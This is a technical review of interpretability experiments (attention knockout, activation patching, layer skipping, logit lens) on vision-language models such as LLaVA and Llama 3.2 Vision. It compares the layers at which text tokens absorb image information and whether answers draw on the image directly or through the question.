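Blocking attention in one layer often has little effect, because the text tokens can get the same information in a neighbouring layer. Researchers therefore block attention in a window of consecutive layers and slide the window through the model. Zhang et al. and Saporita et al. both use a window of nine layers, centred on the layer they plot.

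In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5 13B, text can attend to the image in every layer, so the nine-layer window blocks this attention in nine layers. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B also has 40 layers, but only every fifth layer from 3 to 38 has cross-attention to the image. A window centred on layer 13 covers layers 9 to 17 and blocks one cross-attention layer, while a window centred on layer 14 covers layers 10 to 18 and blocks two. Away from the ends of the model, the window blocks two cross-attention layers at four of every five positions and one at the remaining position.

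This makes the details of the Llama curve misleading. A window centred on a cross-attention layer blocks only that cross-attention layer, so if all eight mattered equally and their effects added up, the smallest drops would appear exactly at the layers that read the image. Windows centred on layers 9, 10, 11 and 12 all block layers 8 and 13, so they are the same intervention and must give the same result. If the windows stop at the ends of the model, the 40 points on Llama's image-to-text curve come from only 15 different interventions, compared with 40 for LLaVA's 40 points.

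Saporita and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with six window widths. The count of blocked layers follows from the positions of the cross-attention layers:

| Window width | Image-reading layers blocked in LLaVA-1.5 13B | Image-reading layers blocked in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 |

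They found that wider windows produced larger drops but left the overall pattern the same. They chose nine layers as a compromise, because narrow windows show only local effects and wide ones suppress too much of the exchange between image and text. That reasoning suits a model that attends to the image in every layer. In Llama, a three-layer window blocks no image attention at two of every five positions, so the measured change there is necessarily zero. Windows of five or fifteen layers always block the same number of cross-attention layers.

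The two interventions are closer in proportion than in number of layers, but they still aren't equal, because some layers carry far more visual information than others. A nine-layer window covers 22.5% of LLaVA's 40 layers, all of which can read the image. In Llama, it covers one or two of the eight cross-attention layers, or 12.5% to 25%, with an average of 22.5% over full windows. A five-layer window covers 12.5% in both models at every position.

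In Llama, blocking attention from the final position to the text affects more layers than blocking its attention to the image. The cross-attention layers contain no text-to-text attention, so a nine-layer window blocks attention to the text in seven or eight layers and attention to the image in the other one or two. The text and image curves on a plot of Llama's results therefore come from interventions of very different sizes, even though both have the same nominal width.

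For these reasons, a larger drop in LLaVA's curve than in Llama's does not show that LLaVA depends more on the image at that depth. The test questions also differ, because Saporita and colleagues test each model only on questions it answers correctly, which leaves about 400 ChartQA questions for LLaVA and 2,000 for Llama. It is safer to compare the approximate depth at which each curve falls.

Blocking attention to the image at every layer avoids the problem of unequal windows. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes such a test on LLaVA-1.6 7B, in which the question cannot attend to the image at any of the 32 layers. The equivalent test in Llama would block the question's access to the image at all eight cross-attention layers. A complete block also catches transfers that extend beyond a window. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) raises the possibility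 of such transfers in MiniCPM-o 2.6, an audio-visual model, after a nine-layer knockout gave unexpected results. However, a complete block cannot show at which layers the transfer happened.

Another option is to count cross-attention layers directly. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses five-layer windows on LLaVA and other concatenation models, but switches off individual cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. One test keeps only the cross-attention layers between layers 15 and 65, and another keeps only those outside that range. Based on the layer numbering in the model's configuration, each test keeps ten of the twenty cross-attention layers.

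### Activation patching

Knockout measures how well a model performs when a researcher blocks a path. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result may not reflect how the model normally works, because the model may switch to another path when its usual one is blocked. The paper relies mainly on activation patching, which leaves all the paths open and changes the information in them.

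The experiment needs two images for which the same question has different answers, such as a brown dog and a black one. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the internal vectors from the run with the black dog. The researcher then runs the model on the brown dog again, replacing the vectors at one group of positions in layer $\ell$ with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "black", the saved vectors carried the colour in a form that later layers used.

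The restoration score follows the probability of the other image's answer, here "black", through three runs. Write $q_{\text{orig}}$ for its probability in the normal run on the original image, $q_{\text{other}}$ for the normal run on the other image, and $q_{\text{patch}}$ for the patched run. The score is

$$R=\frac{q_{\text{patch}}-q_{\text{orig}}}{q_{\text{other}}-q_{\text{orig}}}$$

Suppose "black" has a probability of 0.02 with the brown dog and 0.92 with the black dog. If patching raises it from 0.02 to 0.47, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. A score of 0 means patching did not make the other answer more likely, and 1 means it had the full effect of changing the image. Salazar and colleagues use only pairs that the model answers correctly and clip the score to the range from 0 to 1.

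The experiment tests the image tokens, the question tokens and the final position separately. Patching the question tokens or the final position works unchanged in Llama, because both models have a residual stream at every text position. In Llama, however, this patching cannot have an effect before layer 3, because the text vectors from the two runs are still identical.

Image patching needs a different definition in Llama, which has no image states that change from layer to layer. In LLaVA, replacing the image states at layer 10 also changes them in every later layer. The closest equivalent in Llama is to give the black dog's features to every cross-attention layer from layer 10 onwards, while layers 3 and 8 still receive the brown dog's. Starting the change at layer 3 or earlier reproduces the black dog run exactly and gives a score of 1. Starting it after layer 38 gives 0. Between those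 points, the score can change only at a cross-attention layer, so the curve changes in steps. It is also easy to swap the image at a single layer in Llama, because the features remain separate from the text and the next cross-attention layer can receive the original ones.

Salazar and colleagues leave special tokens out of both the image and text groups, but Llama's image marker is a special token that can carry image information to later text. In either test, if a researcher patches the question tokens but not the marker, the marker could keep supplying information about the original image. The marker should be in the text group or be tested separately.

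Salazar and colleagues tested only models that concatenate image tokens (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5). Their restoration scores therefore can't be compared with a Llama curve from the same study, unlike the knockout results of Saporita and colleagues.

### Layer skipping

Layer skipping tests whether the language model's own processing of the image matters. Palacios and colleagues take the image states at layer $l$ and copy them to a later layer $l'$:

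$$x_i^{(l')}=x_i^{(l)}\quad\text{for every image position } i$$

Layer skipping keeps a range of layers from processing the image. In their version, Palacios and colleagues also block the text from attending to the image in those layers, which is a knockout, and they run the knockout alone for comparison. If accuracy falls under skipping but not under the knockout alone, the skipped layers normally prepare the image states for later use.

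They report benchmark accuracy on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and the model with the image removed from all layers scores 0. This differs from both the probability change and the restoration score. The probability of "brown" can fall a lot without lowering accuracy, because the model can still give the right answer.

Llama's image features pass from the first cross-attention layer to the last unchanged, so copying them does nothing, and the knockout is the only part of the intervention left. To test whether Llama's image features need the processing they get, a researcher would have to skip layers in the vision encoder, such as the eight self-attention layers that Meta added to the end of the encoder.

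A variant of layer skipping would make LLaVA more like Llama. The researcher would copy the image states forward but still let the text attend to them, so that several layers read the same image vectors, as Llama's cross-attention layers do. A drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because LLaVA's later layers were trained on updated image states and might fail on old ones for that reason alone.

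### The logit lens

The last tool decodes a vector partway through the model as if it had come from the last layer. For the final position $N$ after layer $\ell$, the predicted distribution over the vocabulary is

$$P_N^{\ell}=\text{softmax}\big(E\,\text{norm}(h_N^{\ell})\big)$$

where $h_N^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $E$ is the output vocabulary matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before $E$. Zhang and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their formula for brevity. They track the answer both with and without a capital letter, because "brown" and "Brown" are separate tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the lower-case form gains probability first, so a researcher who watched only "Brown" would date the answer too late.

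Information can be present in a vector even when the lens gives it a low probability. Palacios and colleagues compared the lens with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same vectors. On multiple-choice questions in LLaVA 7B, the probe came close to the full model's accuracy around layer 14, while the lens improved later. The vectors already contained the answer at that layer, but not yet in the form that the output matrix uses.

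The lens applies unchanged to Llama's text positions. A researcher can decode the vector just before and just after a cross-attention layer to see which words became more likely. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Llama's input and output vocabulary matrices are separate, and the output matrix has no entry for the image marker. The lens must use the output matrix, so it can never return the marker as its nearest word.

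In LLaVA, the lens can decode each of the 576 image positions after every layer and show whether a patch of the dog becomes more similar to the word "dog". The lens can also be applied to Llama's image features, because they have the same width as its text vectors, but there is little reason to expect meaningful words from it. The text layers never process these features, and the cross-attention layers use them only to compute keys and values.

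It makes more sense to decode what a cross-attention layer adds to a text position, $\tanh(a)\cdot\text{CrossAttn}(y,x)$, because this vector does enter the residual stream. The result shows which words the image makes more likely at that position, whereas the lens in LLaVA shows what an individual patch represents.

### Which tools carry over?

The table shows what a researcher would have to change in an experiment on LLaVA to run it on Llama 3.2 Vision.

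| Tool | Use in Llama 3.2 Vision | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout between text positions | Applies unchanged | Only the text layers in a window count |
| Knockout of some image patches | Applies unchanged | All the blocked weight moves to other patches |
| Knockout of the whole image | New definition | The attention output must be zero, and the researcher must decide whether the feed-forward network runs |
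| Sliding window for image attention | New definition | The width should count cross-attention layers |
| Length-normalised probability change | Applies unchanged | Nothing |
| Patching of text positions | Applies unchanged | The image marker needs its own treatment |
| Patching of the image | New definition | All later cross-attention layers receive the other image's features |
| Restoration score | Applies unchanged | Nothing |
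| Layer skipping on image states | No counterpart | The features never change, so only the knockout remains |
| Logit lens at text positions | Applies unchanged | Nothing |
| Logit lens on image states | No counterpart | Decoding the cross-attention output answers a different question |

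## At what depth do the words take in the image?

In LLaVA, the text takes in most of the visual information it needs within the first half of the layers. Llama 3.2 Vision appears to do the same, although experiments on its two sizes give conflicting results about the earliest cross-attention layers. In several newer concatenation models, the text takes in the information later than in LLaVA, so the depth varies a lot even among models with the same design.

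### Two transfers in LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in four LLaVA models while the models answered questions about photographs. They took 5,525 questions from GQA, a dataset that also records where each object is in the picture. Some ask for a material ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), and others compare two objects ("What is common to the bike and the dog?"). LLaVA-1.5 13B had answered all of them correctly, and Zhang and colleagues left out question types on which its accuracy was below 80%. The results therefore come from questions that are fairly easy for the model.

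In the 13B model, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of the answer at two depths. The first drop, at layers 0 to 4, averaged about 60% over the six question types. The second, near layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the types and was smaller for the two that involve a pair of objects. Each layer number is the centre of a nine-layer window, so the windows centred on layers 4 and 10 overlap at layers 6 to 8. Narrower windows on one question type still showed two separate drops, which merged as the windows grew.

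To find out what information each transfer carries, Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into two groups. For the question "In which part of the image is the dog?", one group contains the patches that overlap the dog and the other contains the rest. Blocking the patches outside the dog caused most of the first drop, and blocking the dog's patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then details of the objects named in the question.

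Patch count can't explain the result by itself. The rest of the picture often has more patches than the object, so blocking it removes more information, but the larger group would then matter more at both depths. Vision encoders also tend to produce a few patch vectors that are much longer than the others and hold information about the whole image. These could account for the first transfer, but Zhang and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test without them (on average 3.3 of the 576 patches). The knockout still doesn't identify what the first transfer contains, so "general impression" is an interpretation based on where the information comes from.

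The same pattern appears in LLaVA-1.6 7B but is less clear in the other two models. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the first drop is much smaller than in the 13B model. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B, a concatenation model built on a Llama language model, has only one visible drop. But when Zhang and colleagues blocked the two groups of patches separately, the rest of the picture mattered more in the lower layers and the objects more in the layers that follow, so a single drop can reflect two transfers.

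Attention brings visual information to the question tokens, but the feed-forward networks also shape what those tokens' vectors represent. Zhang and colleagues switched off either attention or the feed-forward networks at the question positions for nine layers, then looked at the ten words closest to each question vector after the last layer. When the nine layers began at the first layer, removing the feed-forward networks reduced the overlap with the original ten words by about 90%, while removing attention reduced it by about 60%. This test also disrupts how the model processes the question's own words, so it doesn't isolate the processing of visual information.

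The result reaches the final position in the middle layers. About halfway through the 13B model, the probability of the lower-case answer at that position rises from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. By then the model no longer needs the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.6 13B, which also has 40 layers, Zhang and colleagues removed them from the last 20 layers without losing accuracy. This reduced the running time by about 40%, because the average prompt had some 2,000 image tokens and only 11 question tokens.

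### Four stages in Llama 3.2 Vision

*Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2025) studies the cross-attention design on three question-answering benchmarks. One has open-ended questions about natural images, one has multiple-choice questions about natural images, and one has questions about documents. The paper describes four stages. The model first interprets the question, then combines it with the image in the early to middle layers, reasons about the task using the combined representation, and predicts the answer.

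The architecture forces part of this order, because the question passes through three text layers before any visual information reaches it. In LLaVA, visual information can reach the question from the first layer, and the large early drop in the 13B model suggests that it does.

On document questions, Saporita and colleagues found that fusion came later, after the model had processed the meaning of the question. In Llama, this delay means that the first cross-attention layers contribute less and the later ones more. One plausible reason for the delay is that document questions need more precise queries. For a photograph, the word "dog" may be enough to find the right patches. For an invoice, the word "total" could match several lines, so the text layers between the cross-attention layers may first have to combine it with "before tax" or a date.

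### Three models under the same protocol

In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 13B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on three tasks. The models answered questions about text in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign (TextVQA), captioned everyday photographs (COCO 2014), and answered questions about charts after writing out their reasoning (ChartQA). Each model had about 2,000 items per task, except LLaVA, which had 400 on ChartQA.

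The main results cover correct answers only. Saporita and colleagues repeated the analysis on TextVQA questions the models got wrong and found the same patterns in all three models. These errors therefore don't come from taking in the image at an unusual depth. The model may use the wrong patches, or extract the wrong information from the right ones, in the same layers it uses when it answers correctly.

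When Saporita and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the image, the three models differed:

- In LLaVA-1.5, fusion began in the earliest layers and had two stages, as Zhang and colleagues had found on GQA.
- In Llama 3.2 Vision, it began in the first cross-attention layers and had one stage.
- In Qwen2.5-VL, it began only in the middle layers and also had one stage.

Saporita and colleagues identify these stages from curves of the change in probability. They give no layer boundaries and no statistical test for the number of stages.

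The number of stages is the weakest part of the comparison. In Llama 3.2 Vision, nine-layer windows centred on layers 4 to 7 block cross-attention layers 3 and 8 together, so two nearby transfers could appear as one drop. Five-layer windows never block both layers and gave the same overall pattern, so this probably doesn't fully explain the single drop. But dividing the image into relevant and irrelevant patches revealed a second transfer in Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT, and Saporita and colleagues didn't run that test. A single drop in Llama 3.2 Vision or Qwen2.5-VL therefore doesn't rule out the same sequence, in which general information is transferred first and object information second.

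The two Llama studies are also hard to reconcile on when fusion starts. The earlier one found a delay on documents, while *FG-TRACER* reports fusion from the first cross-attention layers on tasks that include reading text in photographs and charts. Reading text in an image is therefore apparently not enough to cause the delay. Long or crowded pages may cause it, but neither study varies the amount of text while keeping everything else the same.

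Saporita and colleagues give numbers only for individual words. For each of the words a model used most often, they recorded the largest fall in its probability when text could not attend to the image. In Llama's reasoning about charts, the probability of "examine" fell by 76.9% and that of "the" by 7.1%. In its captions, "showcasing" fell by 79.5% and "image" by only 0.3%, because so many captions begin with "The image depicts" whatever the photograph shows.

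These figures show that the transfer is concentrated in Llama. Blocking one or two of its eight cross-attention layers removed three quarters of the probability of "examine". In Qwen2.5-VL, where the window blocks nine of 28 layers, the probability of this word fell by 62.2%.

Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relations and procedures depend heavily on the image, while articles and prepositions follow from the language. However, their analysis includes only words more frequent than 90% of the vocabulary in the answers. This excludes most names of particular objects and colours, so the results provide little evidence about a word like "brown". "Examine" doesn't name anything visible, and may depend on the image only because the model would begin its explanation differently without a chart to look at.

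Saporita and colleagues also gave the models a finished chain of reasoning and asked only for the final answer. Blocking attention from text to image then had a much smaller effect in all three models, and almost none in Llama and Qwen. The reasoning already contained the values from the chart. So in long answers, visual information can enter the text many tokens before the final answer, whichever layer it enters at.

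### Which layers can a concatenation model do without?

Knockout in a small window shows where the text normally reads the image. Palacios and colleagues instead measured how many layers the image can skip before accuracy suffers. They tested six models that concatenate image tokens: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 in two sizes each, InternVL2 8B and Cambrian 8B. They used 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. In one series of tests, they had the image skip a growing block of layers, starting from the first. In another, they had it skip five layers at a time.

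All the models kept more than 90% of their normalised score when the image skipped the first six layers. Scores fell to chance only when it skipped about half the network. Skipping five layers made no difference at the beginning or end of the network, and lowered scores most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision 4B.

The same treatment doesn't work for text. When Palacios and colleagues skipped the first few layers on text-only tasks, performance collapsed almost at once. The early layers combine fragments into words and words into phrases, and image tokens seem to need little of this processing.

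In LLaVA, blocking attention from text to image without skipping any processing gave nearly the same curve as skipping. In LLaVA-OneVision 4B, the text did not need to attend to the image between layers 6 and 12, but skipping the image past those layers caused a large loss. The model was still processing the image states in those layers, and the text took in the result later.

Palacios and colleagues blocked attention from all text tokens, including the final position, yet found a smaller effect than the large early drop that Zhang and colleagues measured when blocking only the question tokens. The difference in measures partly explains this, because an answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 0.90 to 0.36, can still be the most likely one. The models also differ, and LLaVA-1.5 7B, for which Palacios and colleagues give the most detail, had only a small early drop in the knockout experiment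 too. Later layers can also provide information that the first six missed, because the image tokens remain available to them.

The two studies do agree that the second transfer happens about a quarter of the way through the network, at layer 10 of the 40-layer LLaVA and layer 8 of the 32-layer LLaVA. There, the question tokens take in the objects they mention, and a gap reduces accuracy the most. The early transfer makes LLaVA more confident in its answer, but the model can often answer correctly without it.

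### When does a photograph resemble its caption?

Palacios and colleagues also compared how a model represents a photograph and a written description of it. They asked the same question once with the image and once with a caption in its place, and recorded the vector at the final position in each layer. If the model represents the brown dog the same way in both cases, prompts whose vectors are close together in the image version should also have vectors that are close together in the caption version.

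Their measure, information imbalance, tests this with nearest neighbours. For each of $N$ prompts, they find the nearest other prompt among the image versions and look up its rank among the neighbours of the same prompt in the caption versions. With $r_i$ for that rank, the imbalance is

$$\Delta_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

If the nearest neighbour is always the same in both sets of vectors, every $r_i$ is 1 and the imbalance is $2/N$, which is close to zero for thousands of prompts. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1. The measure can also be computed from text to image, and the two directions can give different values.

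Visual instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to answer questions about images, brought the two versions closest together in the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues then used photographs from seven classification datasets to find out at what depth the final position represents what the picture shows. They gave the model ten possible classes, labelled with letters that changed from one photograph to the next, and counted how many of the 30 nearest neighbours of each photograph's vector at that position belonged to the same class. Because the letters changed, vectors that encoded only the answer "A" or "B" would not group by class.

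| Model | Layers | Skipping the image hurts most | Image and caption most alike | Best grouping by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | around layer 8 | layers 6–13 | layer 12 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32 | around layer 12 | layers 8–13 | layer 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | 36 | around layer 16 | layers 16–22 | layer 20 |

In all three models, the final position groups photographs best about four layers after the point where skipping the image does the most harm. The exact interval may be a coincidence, since the depths are approximate, but the order fits the knockout results. Visual information reaches the text first, and the final position represents the content of the image a few layers later. The grouping weakens in later layers, as the vector comes to represent the letter of the answer.

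A training experiment gives weaker evidence that the middle layers matter. Palacios and colleagues repeated instruction tuning while updating only some of the language model's layers. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, training layers 6 to 16 gave 98.9% of the fully trained model's score, while training the other 21 layers gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision 4B, training layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and training the others gave 98.0%. Training the middle layers worked better, but the gaps are small, so the model can learn most of the task even when its middle layers are frozen during this stage.

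### Half the cross-attention layers of Llama 90B

Palacios and colleagues tested the cross-attention design on Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. They kept the cross-attention layers in one range, switched off the rest and divided the resulting score by the full model's score. The layer counts below follow from the configuration on Hugging Face.

| Range kept | Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Overall |
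|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 65 | 11 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 103.5% |
| Outside 10 to 65 | 9 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| 15 to 65 | 10 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Outside 15 to 65 | 10 | 38.4% | 48.0% | 50.1% | 44.6% |

The split at 15 is the fairer comparison because it compares ten layers with ten. Keeping the middle ten preserved almost the whole score, while keeping the outer ten preserved less than half, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. Most of the overall figures average seven benchmarks, but the 44.6% averages only five, because the two versions of MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, have no result for that condition. The gap is more than 40 points on both open-ended and spatial questions, where the results are complete.

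Some questions are easy to guess, so scores relative to the full model are hard to interpret unless we also know the model's score with no image. Palacios and colleagues report no-image scores for the concatenation models but not for Llama. On the same seven benchmarks, InternVL2 keeps an average of 47% of its normal score without the image. Llama's 39.5% with only its nine outer cross-attention layers is no better. If Llama does about as well as InternVL2 without the image, those nine layers may provide almost no usable visual information on their own.

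The outer layers may still be useful in the intact model. In training, the late layers learned to form queries from text vectors that already contained visual information added by the middle layers. Turning off the middle layers therefore gives the late ones vectors unlike those in training. The experiment shows that the model can do without the outer layers if it keeps the middle ones, but not without the middle layers if it keeps the outer ones.

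Some of the raw scores may be misleading. Llama 90B scored 0.0 on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture. POPE uses the F1 score, which is zero only if the scoring program accepts no correct "yes" answers. Llama can recognise objects, since it correctly answers 78.0% of the questions in SEED-Bench, another test of image understanding, so the zero is probably due to the form of its answers. Palacios and colleagues give this explanation for similarly low scores from Cambrian. Llama's 25.7 on ChartQA may have the same cause, since the much smaller InternVL2 scored 82.6.

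The averages in the table include neither benchmark, and POPE could not be included because that would require dividing by a score of zero. But GQA and VQAv2, which are included, also require an exact match with the expected answer, and Llama 90B scored below LLaVA-1.5 7B on both. If the full model loses points for its wording, switching off some layers could raise the score by making the answers shorter or more regular. The 108.5% on multiple-choice questions is therefore poor evidence that the outer layers do harm. Wording could also lower the score of the version with only outer layers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Palacios and colleagues found a larger gap on benchmarks that depend more on the image, as would be expected if visual information were lost.

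### First layers or middle layers?

*FG-TRACER* finds that fusion in Llama 11B starts at the first cross-attention layers, while Llama 90B loses nothing when layers 3 and 8 are turned off. Some of this conflict disappears when depth is expressed as a share of the network. The range from layer 10 to layer 65 in a 100-layer model corresponds roughly to layers 4 to 26 in a 40-layer model. In the 11B model, that range contains cross-attention layers 8, 13, 18 and 23. Layer 8 is a fifth of the way through the smaller model but less than a tenth of the way through the larger one, so only layer 3 remains in dispute.

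The two experiments also tested layer 3 in different ways. Saporita and colleagues blocked a few layers in an otherwise intact model and measured the probability of the answer. Palacios and colleagues switched off about half of the cross-attention layers and measured accuracy. Llama 11B may take in visual information at layer 3 and give the answer a somewhat lower probability without it, yet still answer correctly because layers 8 and 13 provide the same information. Similarly, in LLaVA-1.5, blocking the first layers lowers the probability of the answer, but accuracy falls little when the image skips them.

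The 90B results give a small clue about one early layer, because the two middle ranges in the table differ only by cross-attention layer 13. Keeping it raised the score on open-ended questions from 94.3% to 96.8% and on spatial questions from 93.6% to 96.7%. Layer 13 therefore contributes something, but the ten later layers score nearly as high without it. The outer groups don't isolate layers 3 and 8 in the same way, because they also include seven layers near the end of the network.

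Model size may account for the rest. The first cross-attention layer comes after three text layers in both models, but the smaller model has 32 text layers and the larger has 80. If the larger model spreads the interpretation of the question over more layers, its queries at layer 3 may be too crude to select useful patches. The studies also used different tasks, captions and written reasoning in one and mostly short answers in the other.

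Running the 90B test on the 11B model would help distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could keep four cross-attention layers (8, 13, 18 and 23) and switch off the other four (3, 28, 33 and 38), again an equal split. If accuracy stayed about the same but the probability of the answer fell, the conflict would come from the difference in measures. If accuracy fell sharply, the smaller model would depend on its first cross-attention layer in a way the larger one doesn't.

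The evidence so far suggests that both sizes of Llama fuse image and text in the early to middle layers, and that the middle layers are sufficient in the 90B model. Lee and colleagues also found that Llama's cross-attention selects most of its visual features in early layers and changes the selection little afterwards. However, which patches a layer selects doesn't determine how much their information affects the answer.

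### How late can fusion happen?

Concatenation models take in the image at a wide range of depths. Skipping the image does the most harm a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5 7B and 44% of the way through LLaVA-OneVision 4B. *FG-TRACER* shows a similar contrast between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. These models differ in language model, vision encoder and amount of training, so the studies can't show which difference makes some models take in the image later.

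To find the depth at which fusion ends, Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the vectors at all image positions to zero at one layer in seven models and measured accuracy on six question-answering datasets. Since each layer passes its vectors on to the next, this removes the image from that layer onwards. Accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the vectors in the early layers, but no longer fell when they did so after layers 18 to 20. Together with the results of Palacios and colleagues, this indicates that in LLaVA-1.5 7B the text positions can start taking in image information as late as layer 6 and have the information they need by about layer 20 of 32.

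In several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, accuracy dropped again when Song and colleagues set the image vectors to zero at a much deeper layer, near layer 29 in the LLaVA models. They call this stage a review, in which the model uses the image again before answering. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no similar drop.

A second reading of the image probably doesn't explain the late drop in accuracy. Removing the image at layer 25 should also make it unavailable at layer 29, so if the model needed it there, the earlier removal would do at least as much damage. But accuracy barely changed after the removal at layer 25. Setting the image states to zero may itself cause the late drop. After a removal at layer 25, the next few layers can write ordinary values back into the image positions, even though the visual information is gone. After a removal at layer 29, the next layer attends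 to hundreds of vectors unlike any it processed in training. Palacios and colleagues copied the image states forward and blocked attention to them instead of setting them to zero, and they found no loss near the end of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

*Process-then-Retrieve* reports alignment in later layers than the other studies covered here. It examines PaliGemma 3B and Qwen2-VL by comparing representations, patching attention and tracing contributions to the residual stream. It finds that the early layers mainly process the text and leave the image vectors nearly unchanged, and that only the final layers show significant alignment between text and image or much attention to the image. It links this text-first order to these models' tendency to follow expectations from language when the image contradicts them.

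For Qwen2-VL, this seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that removing the image after layer 20 does little harm. The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "alignment". Palacios and colleagues compared LLaVA's image states with the vectors for a caption's words, using the same imbalance measure, on which lower values mean greater similarity. After instruction tuning, the imbalance was 0.44 in the early layers, 0.33 in the middle layers and 0.14 in the late ones. LLaVA's image states therefore resemble text most closely in the late layers, long after the question tokens have taken in the image information they use. Using this resemblance to locate fusion would place it near the end of LLaVA too.

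Resemblance can't explain the late attention to the image, though. One possible explanation is the final position, which *FG-TRACER* found takes information directly from the image in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL. This would add a late path from the image to the answer without changing the depth at which the question tokens take in the image. PaliGemma is a special case because its image tokens can attend to the question. They can collect information about the question throughout the network, so there is less need for the text tokens to take in the image early.

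## Does the answer come from the image directly or through the question?

Concatenation models get visual information both directly from the image tokens and through the question tokens. They usually use the direct route to name an object, but they usually rely on the question tokens to say where one object is relative to another. Knockout experiments suggest that Llama 3.2 Vision also uses the direct route, but no published experiment seems to have tested which route it relies on more when both are available.

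### Two conclusions about LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their knockout experiments on LLaVA that the final position gets its visual information from the question tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence in the same model family that this information comes directly from the image tokens. They gave photographs to LLaVA-1.5 7B with questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started its answer with "It is a", so that the next token had to name the object. They stopped the final position from attending to parts of the image. The table gives accuracy on 100 questions, relative to the intact model.

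| The final position cannot attend to | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches and their neighbours | 100% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 67% |
| All other patches | 88% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 82% |

Neo and colleagues conclude that the final position gets information about the object directly from the image in the middle to late layers, and that the model takes in context from the rest of the image in earlier layers.

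Two thirds of the answers stayed correct even when the final position was blocked from attending to the object at every layer. The information for those answers could have come through the question tokens, which could still attend to the whole image, or from patches outside the object. The experiment therefore shows that the final position gets information directly from the object's patches, but not that this is the main route.

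Neo and colleagues also tested a proposal by Basu and colleagues that LLaVA first summarises the image in the last row of patches. They blocked that row from attending to the rest of the image, and accuracy did not change whichever window of layers they blocked, so LLaVA doesn't need such a summary, at least for naming objects.

### Two images with different answers

Salazar and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by patching Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on three tasks: recognition (what an object is), localisation (where it is in the picture) and spatial relations (where it is relative to another object). For each task they made 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes on a white background, and they also used photographs.

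The two pictures in a synthetic pair differ only in what the question asks about. For example, a recognition pair might show a red star and a red circle in the same place. For recognition in photographs, Salazar and colleagues reused Neo and colleagues' questions, such as "What is the person holding?", with photographs of different objects. For the other two tasks, they mirrored a photograph, which turns "left" into "right".

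In the main test, the model processes the picture of the star, but its question tokens get their vectors from the run with the circle, in every layer. The final position can now find "star" in the image tokens and "circle" in the question tokens. The model's answer shows which of them it relies on. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question tokens |
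|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. In recognition tasks, replacing the image tokens changed the answer even in deep layers, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. In spatial relation tasks, patching changed the answer at the image tokens in early layers, at the question tokens in deeper layers, and at the final position deeper still. Once the information had reached the question tokens, replacing the image tokens no longer changed the answer.

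To locate an object, the model uses the direct route for synthetic pictures and the text-mediated route for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model has to find the one in the question before it can report a position. A single shape on a white background needs no search. The results for spatial relations fit this explanation, because the synthetic pictures in that task contain two shapes, and the model does use the question tokens there. But the two kinds of image also differ in other ways, such as the synthetic pairs including "top" and "bottom" while the mirrored photographs test only left and right. Adding irrelevant shapes to the synthetic localisation pictures would test the explanation more directly.

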